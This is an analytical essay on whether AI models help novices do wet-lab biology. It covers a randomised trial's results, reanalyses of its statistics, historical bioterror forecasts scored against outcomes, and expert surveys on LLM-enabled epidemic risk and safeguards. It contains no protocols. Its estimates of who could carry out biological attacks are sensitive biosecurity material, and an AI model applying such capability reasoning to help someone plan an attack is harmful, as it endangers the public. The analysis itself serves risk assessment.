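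For the core sequence, the raw ratio is 0.79 but the pooled ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The pooled ratio is higher because people with AI did better on the other tasks. Pooling is justified only if help with one task is good evidence of help with another. That is a reasonable assumption for tasks in the same laboratory, but the researchers chose this method after the main analysis had proved uninformative. The three other versions of the model they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

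Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.32 would mean that 87 of every 1,000 such novices could finish the sequence with AI, compared with 66 without it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' odds of answering written questions correctly by about four.

#### Partial progress

The AI group also got further through the tasks it didn't finish. It had the higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it counts steps differently.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets started on a task because of AI can count towards every later step as well.

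A better method counts only the furthest step each person reached. On that measure, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Results at the planned halfway marks are similar, with the AI group ahead on every task but one.

How much this matters for the capable pool depends on why the people who got further didn't finish. A longer trial would have let some of them finish if they had only run out of time, but none if they had reached an obstacle that AI couldn't get them past.

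### Why the advice didn't help more

People in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison may slightly understate how helpful AI was, because participants could split their votes among several models. Still, the result fits what researchers say about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone perform a technique may teach it better than reading about it.

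Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Some participants may have used AI badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on one. For growing cells, people who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed. The odds ratio of 1.39 suggests a benefit, but its range is wide (0.71 to 2.73) and includes no effect.

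A simpler explanation is that the advice was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. One task included a planning stage that participants could complete entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. Sixty people in the AI group reached this stage, and the original coding recorded 56 of them as getting it right. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 finished the task.

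This changes how much of the failure was due to poor manual skill. The twelve successes are 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. If all 60 had worked from a sound plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished. The AI group's success rate on that task would then have been 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% in the internet group.

That is close to a best case for AI, because people who ended up with a good plan may also have been better at lab work, and correcting the others' plans wouldn't have made them more skilled. The internet group presumably made planning mistakes too, and counts from the AI group alone can't show which group had more people fail because of them. Still, the reanalysis undermines a popular reading of the trial, that novices had good advice and failed only because they lacked practice.

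### Two other sources of evidence

The earlier pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory points in the same direction as the pooled estimate but is far too small to add much evidence. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine task with harmless bacteria over three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

| | Internet only (5 people) | With AI (5 people) |
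|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. The figure for the result after two attempts is 50%. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes the final counts even harder to interpret.

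The staff's observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, the staff had novices use a version of ChatGPT that could hear and see, expecting them to prefer it to text. The novices found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The later model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

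Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good test task is one that hardly anyone can finish without AI. Active Site's core sequence came close to meeting that standard, but hardly anyone finished it with AI either, so the comparison depended on a handful of people. The ideal task would be nearly impossible without AI and manageable with it, but nobody can identify one until they know how much AI helps.

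The UK AI Security Institute sounds more positive, saying that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its December 2025 trends report gives no success rates, participant numbers, task descriptions or results for people without AI. The institute says it aims to release more.

The institute's statement is compatible with Active Site's result. Four novices with AI also succeeded at a hard sequence of laboratory tasks in Cambridge, but so did five without it. The link between AI use and success is hard to interpret, because people who are more determined or whose experiments are going well may ask the AI more questions. Active Site looked for the same link and found no clear sign of it.

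### Whether the result still holds

#### Newer models

The most serious objection is that the trial tested models that are well out of date. Companies have replaced all of them, some several times. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

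They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size. Correcting the advice removes one cause of failure, though people who had a workable plan still failed more often than they succeeded.

Active Site says it will repeat the trial, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to be public as of early December 2026. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

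The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session on 22 August 2025. If open-weight models were the usual four to eight months behind closed ones, models about as good as those in the trial were becoming free to download around the time the results came out.

#### Time and motivation

The trial was short for people learning from scratch. In the survey that Righetti used, forecasters expected a STEM graduate's chance of success to be about nine times as high after a year as after three months. More time would presumably raise the success rate in both groups, but the ratio between them could rise or fall. It would fall if AI mainly saves time, as with growing cells, because the internet group would eventually catch up. It would rise if AI gets people past obstacles that would otherwise stop them for good.

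Participants earned hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, a weaker motive than that of someone set on causing harm. The trial's rules also barred them from studying in the evenings or asking other people for help, both of which such a person could do.

In other ways the trial was much easier than real life. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. The 6% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could do dangerous work. The comparison between the groups is more informative than either success rate, since both groups had the same advantages and limits.

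#### People with some training

Another objection is that novices were the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the exact field would mostly gain speed and help with problems.

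The trial can't settle whether people with more biology experience gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign that they do, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and most participants had very little experience. On a 30-point scale of prior experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

Novices are worth studying because they far outnumber partly trained people, but the smaller group can add more people to the pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the success rate of a million novices from 1% to 1.4%, and that of 100,000 partly trained people from 20% to 40%. AI would then add 4,000 capable people from the first group and 20,000 from the second. If partly trained people also benefit sooner, repeated trials of novices would show little effect until well after AI had begun to enlarge the pool.

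There is little evidence, however, that trained people gain more from AI in laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The report covers scientists who already know their methods, not people learning a new specialty. The obvious next step is a trial that gives biology graduates or technicians an unfamiliar task, with and without AI, but none seems to have been published.

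### Righetti's lessons from running it

Righetti set out five lessons from the trial on the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first is that such trials take too long to run before each release. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while this trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, about every six months, with each covering several models. Companies would keep using written tests for individual releases and use the trials to judge how far to trust those tests.

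Such a schedule works only if a company can correct its mistakes. When a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. That isn't possible with open-weight models, so Righetti excludes them from the proposal.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two written tests, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing one more model on people who are already there adds little. Finding staff is harder than finding money. A team of four spent more than a year on the project, and Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such an operation.

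Trials with experts will be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, novel research has no agreed standard for success, and work closer to real dangers needs stricter oversight. Righetti argues for starting pilots now, because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

Righetti also warns against treating any trial as conclusive, since nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate what AI does outside them. Participants may be slow to learn to use a model, and other people may spend months building better tools on top of it. For that reason, and because safeguards take months to develop, the last lesson is that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

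Righetti's strongest argument for the trial is that it measured what novices can do in a laboratory without AI. Before 2025, experts disagreed widely about this, so claims about uplift had no agreed starting point. Five of the 76 novices without AI succeeded. That baseline is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 3% to 14%, but the next trial can build on it.

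## Forecasts of biological attacks before AI assistance

Experts were estimating the probability of a biological attack twenty years before Active Site's trial, and many of their deadlines have now passed. These forecasts indirectly test beliefs about how many people could carry out an attack, because those who expected one often argued that this number was growing. None of the attacks they described has clearly happened. This is evidence against forecasts that an attack was very likely, but it hardly counts against a forecast of 10%. It also can't show whether anyone was wrong about the number of capable people.

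### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. He asked them for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" and published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were 19.7% and 32.6%.

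A few very high answers explain part of that gap. Three of the 83 answers to the five-year question were above 75%, and four of the 79 to the ten-year question were 97% or more. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, also noticed that answers from 50% to 59% were oddly common. For a biological attack within five years, 8.4% of answers fell in that range, compared with 3.6% in the range just below and 1.2% in the one just above. They suspect that many people wrote exactly 50%. Some may have meant that they had no idea, which would raise the average without anyone expecting an attack.

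Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing the survey omit this warning. The question also didn't specify how many deaths count as "numerous", but this caused no dispute because, according to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in the survey had happened by 2024.

### The 2008 commission

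In December 2008, a US commission published a congressionally mandated report on weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says* (Kellerhals, 2008) quotes the commission's forecast that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013.

Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says* turned the commission's sentence into a forecast of a major biological attack. That sentence also covers nuclear and other unconventional weapons, so the commission could have thought a biological attack less likely than not. It sets no minimum size for an attack, so a literal reader might count a small poisoning. It also begins with a condition, which lets a defender say that nothing happened because governments acted. If the commission meant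 an attack with many deaths, and governments did too little to satisfy the condition, the forecast was wrong.

According to Discover, the commission acknowledged in its report that terrorist groups still couldn't make weapons out of pathogens, but warned that they could gain the ability by finding scientists willing to share or sell their knowledge. Its forecast therefore depended more on a few capable people helping terrorists than on growth in the number of people with the skill.

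Some politicians went further. Leitenberg (2009) quotes William Frist, then a senator, who in 2005 called a biological terrorist attack within ten years "inevitable".

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on a website for public wagers that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with effects as bad as an attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so the event could qualify with far fewer than a million deaths. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017. Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the stake as $400, and the winnings were to go to charity.

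Neither man gave a probability for the event. A bet at even stakes would normally suggest that Rees thought it at least as likely as not, but $400 for charity is a weak incentive. In their joint account, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Rees says he fervently hoped to lose.

COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed that they couldn't dismiss a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they put off settling.

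According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, that they took their criterion and deadline from the forecasting website Metaculus. A Metaculus question with the same threshold and deadline, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", and Pinker won under the agreed rule.

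The rule depended on what agencies were prepared to say, so an agency that took no position helped Pinker as much as one that favoured an animal origin. By then both bettors leaned towards a laboratory leak, and Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of one at 0.6. Pinker wrote in his letter that his winning doesn't resolve the scientific question.

Later evidence hasn't resolved COVID-19's origin either. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June, the chair of a World Health Organization expert group said most scientific data pointed to an animal origin. According to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025), the group never got the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident.

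Even proof of a leak would reveal little about how many people could carry out an attack, because it would show only that trained scientists in a specialist institute can have a disastrous accident.

### Metaculus's questions

Metaculus also asked about attacks directly. In its *Pandemic series* (2016), 81 forecasters gave a 32% chance to an attack using a genetically engineered virus by 2020. The series' forecast for an attack on crops or livestock by the same date was 5%. Other questions concerned events that might come before an attack. Metaculus forecasters gave a 29% chance to reports of a terrorist group obtaining a viable sample of a biological weapon, and 15% to a reported theft of a potential agent in the United States by 2020. All four questions resolved as "No".

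### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if no attack happens | Score if one happens | Quiet periods in a row needed to reject the forecast |
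|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 299 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 14 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 3 |

The last column shows how long a period without an attack would have to be before it had less than a 5% chance of occurring, if the forecast were right every time. For five-year forecasts, that is 145 years at 10% and 15 years at 70%.

These are the scores for the main forecasts:

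| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, five years | about 2010 | 10% median, 19.7% average | no attack | 0.01 median, 0.04 average |
| Lugar survey, ten years | about 2015 | 20% median, 32.6% average | no attack | 0.04 median, 0.11 average |
| Frist | about 2015 | "inevitable" (100%) | no major attack | 1 |
| 2008 commission, any such weapon | end of 2013 | above 50% | no major attack | above 0.25 |
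| Rees and Pinker | end of 2020 | none stated | Pinker won, origin disputed | none |
| Metaculus, engineered virus | 2020 | 32% | no attack | 0.10 |

A forecaster's score on the bet would depend almost entirely on the origin of COVID-19. Someone who had given Rees's event a 10% chance would score 0.01 if the virus came from animals and 0.81 if it came from a laboratory.

An event forecast at 10% should fail to occur nine times out of ten, so a period without attacks is weak evidence that such a forecast was wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, read too much into four years without an attack when it remarked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

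Booker and colleagues make a similar mistake. They calculate that if the average five-year answers were right, there was roughly an even chance of seeing no attack of a given type in 15 years, and they conclude that the experts predicted no better than a coin flip. But when a forecast gives an outcome about even odds, that outcome is only weak evidence against the forecast. They also count only the people who answered exactly 0% as correct, which would make every forecast of a small risk wrong. In their own example for nuclear attacks, adding the years without an attack to the survey answers lowers the five-year average from 16.4% to 12.8%, which suggests that those years should change the forecast only a little.

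A low Brier score doesn't prove good judgement either. The four Metaculus forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.05, which looks excellent. If all four probabilities had been exactly right, the expected average would have been 0.15, because at least one of the events would probably have happened. When no attack happens, the lowest forecast gets the best score, so someone who always answers 0% has a perfect score until an attack happens. The four forecasts may have been too high, but if they were right and the events were independent, there was a 39% chance that none of the events would happen.

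### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to get more careful forecasts by having people argue with one another. Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes the 14 biological questions and gives the median answers to several of them:

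| Expected number of events by 2050 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by groups or individuals outside governments, over 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Attacks by states, over 1,000 deaths | 1.4 | 1 |
| Attacks by groups or individuals outside governments, over 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 |
| Attacks by states, over 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 |
| Escapes from laboratories, over 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.68 |

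The organisers planned for disputes over laboratory escapes like the one that delayed settlement of the bet between Rees and Pinker. A panel of experts will estimate the chance that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and an outbreak with a 30% chance will count as 0.3 of an event. This avoids waiting for proof, but it makes the result depend on the panel's judgement.

None of the forecasts in the table has reached its deadline. Only two of the 14 questions came due in 2024. They concerned malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines, so accuracy on them is poor evidence of accuracy about attacks. The early years are also a weak test of the attack forecasts. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the superforecasters' median of one non-state attack by 2050 implies an 87% chance of none in the first four years. The experts' median of two implies a 75% chance.

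The experts' answers need particular caution. Only 14 of the 80 were biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, and Williams expects these experts were more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. Their forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their median for attacks with over 100,000 deaths was zero, yet they gave a 10.25% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or that they had in mind some route the tournament didn't ask about.

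### Too large a pool, or too much willingness

Most teams in the tournament expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. Many forecasters also doubted that anyone would want a weapon they couldn't aim. A forecast of attacks combines both judgements, either of which could be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2005 an analyst believed 100,000 people could carry out an attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. That implies a 63% chance of at least one attack in ten years. Ten years pass quietly, and the analyst decides that the forecast was ten times too high. There are two simple ways to correct it:

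| | Smaller pool | Less willingness |
|---|---|---|
| People able | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly chance for each | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of ten quiet years | 90% | 90% |
| Attacks per year if a new tool makes 90,000 more people able | 0.1 | 0.019 |

Both corrections fit the record equally well, and a longer quiet record wouldn't help. In Sotos's formula, the chance of no attack in $y$ years is close to $e^{-EPy}$ when $P$ is small. The number of able people, $E$, and the yearly chance for each, $P$, affect it only through their product. But the two corrections lead to very different expectations about a tool that makes people more capable. If the pool was small, the tool multiplies the yearly attacks by ten, and if willingness was low, it doesn't quite double them. (Both figures assume that the newcomers are as likely to attack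 as the people who were able before.)

Rees separately forecast the size of the pool, arguing in a passage Ridley quotes that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions" of people able to cause a biological catastrophe. The bet didn't test this forecast, since its result depended on whether an event happened. Esvelt's and Righetti's estimates, from 5,000 to 89,000 people, fit "thousands" better than "millions", but they are for recreating a known virus, which may be easier than causing a catastrophe. Researchers can check a forecast of how fast techniques spread against university course records, but no record exists of how many people could do what Rees described.

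Pinker treated motive and ability separately. He argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that even fewer also have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Analysts writing in CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal on terrorism, made the same distinction when they assessed the effects of COVID-19. They thought the pandemic had improved some terrorists' biological capabilities modestly at most. They also thought it might attract apocalyptic cults and some extremists to biological weapons, but would probably put off most other groups. In the same issue, Audrey Kurth Cronin argued that the most significant new risks come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives. Those scientists are already in the pool of capable people, so a change in their intentions would raise the risk without enlarging the pool.

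Failed attempts could help distinguish the two errors. If many people wanted to attack but few were able, investigators should find many failures. Bleek's count of only two known efforts outside governments suggests that willingness is low. But people who doubt they could succeed may never begin, which would leave no trace. If so, a tool that made the work look easier could increase the number of attempts before it made anyone more capable.

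## Forecasts of what AI would do for novices

The older forecasts mostly concerned how likely an attack was. In two later surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, asked how AI would change the danger. Some of the answers can already be checked. In the survey that closed in February 2025, most respondents expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. In the other, about Active Site's trial, most respondents expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

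Plenty of evidence besides these two mistakes shows that AI tends to pass tests sooner than forecasters expect. The evidence that it helps people less than forecast comes from one trial in which nine people succeeded, which is weak support for a general rule.

### A fivefold rise in risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

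They then described 13 abilities AI might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the answer. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other abilities raised it by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

These experts were closer to laboratory work than the few biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology. But the institute recruited partly from think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, where people worried about the subject are probably overrepresented.

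Most experts expected AI to acquire these abilities between 2030 and 2040. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and that respondents didn't know SecureBio was already testing models for one of these abilities. SecureBio and the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, which concerned long written answers.

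### Why the risk didn't simply become 1.5%

TIME's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". That seems to follow, since the experts had said 1.5% if AI passed the test, and it passed. Suppose one expert held both median views. If $q$ is that expert's probability that AI would pass by early 2026, and $r$ is the risk if it didn't, then

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r$$

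Since $r$ can't be negative, the expert gave a probability $q$ of at most 20% to something that happened within months. Now that it has happened, the expert should move to 1.5%, unless other news points the other way.

The surprise is itself news of that kind, though. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s is probably picturing a much more capable system than o3, perhaps one able to guide a beginner through a whole project. o3's pass may have shown that the test was easier for AI than people thought, not that the system they had pictured had arrived early. Some of the increase to 1.5% also probably had little to do with virology advice, because such an early pass would have suggested faster AI progress in general, and therefore much stronger models by 2028.

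The survey about the trial provides a rough check, because it asked a different group nearly the same question after o3's result was public.

| | Survey on AI and epidemics | Survey on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| When | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 at the earliest, and again three months later |
| Who | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists |
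| Human-caused event in 2028 | over 100,000 deaths | at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Median risk | 0.3% (experts) | 0.3%, then 0.2% |

The median had not risen to 1.5%, even though the later question was slightly broader. This doesn't prove that the original experts would have stayed at 0.3%, because the samples differ and some later respondents may not have heard about o3. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the original experts again, but no results appear to be public.

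Forecasters also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. In the survey on the trial, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, meaning at most one such event in 20,000 years, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, meaning at least one a century. The intervals that the institute's summary gives for the earlier survey describe uncertainty about the median, which can be small even when individual experts disagree this much.

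### The estimated effect of safeguards

Williams and colleagues also asked what safeguards would achieve if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus:

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 90%. The result was similar when AI enabled only a tenth of non-experts.

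This scenario assumes demanding safeguards. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and major economies would have to make DNA companies screen both customers and orders. The most advanced models would also have to be closed, a requirement missing from the institute's list of key findings. Without that requirement, open-weight models would undo the protection against jailbreaking within months. The 0.4% is therefore the experts' guess for a world with laws that didn't exist when they answered, and it is weak evidence of what voluntary safeguards at a few companies would achieve.

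### What 77 people expected from the trial

Active Site told the institute about its trial in August 2025. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. These are the medians:

| | People | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | between the other two groups | between the other two groups | |
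| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the AI group was five times too high, but it was still more accurate than the estimate from Active Site's pilot work.

Forecasters overrated novices in general and probably also overestimated how much AI would help them, but the trial is much better evidence of the first mistake. The forecasters' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.3, which falls within the trial's wide 95% interval for that ratio. The trial is more informative about the gain in percentage points, because forecasters expected 15 points and the interval stops at about 7. But if they had started from the correct baseline of 6.6% and multiplied it by 2.3, they would have predicted a gain of 8 or 9 points, only just outside the interval. Nobody can therefore say how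 much they overestimated AI's effect.

### Whether superforecasters knew better

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, and the virologists' were furthest away. The institute suggests that forecasting skill may help more with such questions than subject knowledge, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

The evidence that the forecaster groups differ is weak. The biggest contrast, between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's, has a P value of 0.065. The same comparison for the internet group has a P value of 0.179. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gives 0.239 for the AI group and 0.727 for the internet group, so those differences could easily arise by chance. The institute also resampled its data and found the same order of groups in more than 75% of the samples. It calls the order robust, which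 seems generous because nearly a quarter of the samples may have given a different order.

The superforecasters' advantage is clearer in a ranking based on 12 questions about the trial. They took 10 of the top 15 places, when about six would be expected by chance, and virologists took none. But novices did badly in the trial, so anyone with a generally low opinion of novices would have scored well on many of the questions.

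The virologists' forecasts also look better on how much AI multiplies the number of people who can finish, which is the question that matters most for the capable pool. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3 and the superforecasters' imply 2.0, while the trial found 0.8. This comparison is rough because a ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of each person's ratio. The virologists' main mistake was to think that nearly a third of novices could do the work without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn.

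*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a larger study of forecasts across 100 projects, found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate and that more confident people were less accurate. That makes the virologists' poor result less surprising, although predicting a social experiment differs from predicting bench work.

### How the result changed people's minds

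Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median forecast of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Individual answers are better evidence of a change than the median. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If those who changed their forecast had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

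The trial may not fully explain why the forecasts changed, because the forecasters also saw one another's answers. Their forecasts ended up much closer together, which the institute takes as a sign of growing consensus. But people tend to move towards a group's view when they see it, whether or not they have learned anything about the subject.

Forecasters who predicted the trial's results more accurately were only slightly less worried about an outbreak. Among the 15 most accurate, the median estimate of the risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards.

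#### A larger effect in a future trial

The institute also asked how the risk would change if a 2026 repeat with newer models found that more novices succeeded with AI:

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

For a fivefold increase in the number of novices who succeed, the forecasters only slightly more than doubled their estimate of the risk, so they did not treat risk as proportional to the number of able novices. Their answers lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% for a success rate of zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point added to the success rate. This suggests that about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate comes from sources other than novices using AI. That is plausible, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and trained people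 can cause either.

The 1.3% in the last row is almost the same as the 1.25% that Williams and colleagues got for half of non-experts making influenza, even though making influenza should be harder than Active Site's core tasks. The forecasters apparently treated the trial as a good guide to the harder work, and most of them said that success at the two would be strongly correlated.

#### Forecasts for repeating the trial

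After learning the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. In a group of 77, that is about five people in 2026 and eight in 2030, compared with four in 2025. A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to detect changes this small. At 11%, it would have at most about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference from the internet group's 6.6%.

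Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, but it is far too narrow as a prediction of the result, because chance alone would typically move the success rate of 77 people by about three points.

The forecasts may also be too low. The November 2026 review by Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2025 often gave participants wrong advice and that newer models are more accurate. Forecasters who blamed the poor result on participants' poor manual skills would have had little reason to expect better models to help.

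### Whether the two mistakes make a rule

Forecasters have underestimated AI on many tests besides the virology one. In the 2022 tournament, language models beat expectations on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. The evidence about practical effects is mixed:

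| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a top virology team on a test | after 2030 | by April 2025 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
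| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | not yet | not yet |
| Novices with AI completing the trial's core tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

Only the laboratory trial fits the second half of the rule, that forecasters generally overrate AI's practical use. The forecasts for work tasks and revenue were too low, and those for GDP and employment were about right.

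The people predicting Active Site's trial may also have overestimated its effect for a reason unrelated to AI, just as they would have for a trial of a new teaching method. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters overestimate the effects of experiments on average, and most of those experiments presumably had nothing to do with AI.

A narrower version of the rule seems more defensible. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at work it can finish on a computer, and in the one case with data, they overestimated how much it would help beginners with work they must finish by hand. A 2026 repeat of the trial would test this, since accurate advice that is easy to get might help beginners after all.

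Some of the evidence for underestimation is weaker than it looks because it comes from forecasts scored before their deadlines. If someone predicts that AI will reach a score by the end of 2026 and it does so in April, the forecast can be counted as too slow immediately, but a forecast that was too fast can't be counted as wrong until the year ends. Early scoring therefore includes a larger share of the forecasts that were too slow than of those that were too fast. This can't explain misses of five years or more, but it may exaggerate how common underestimation is.

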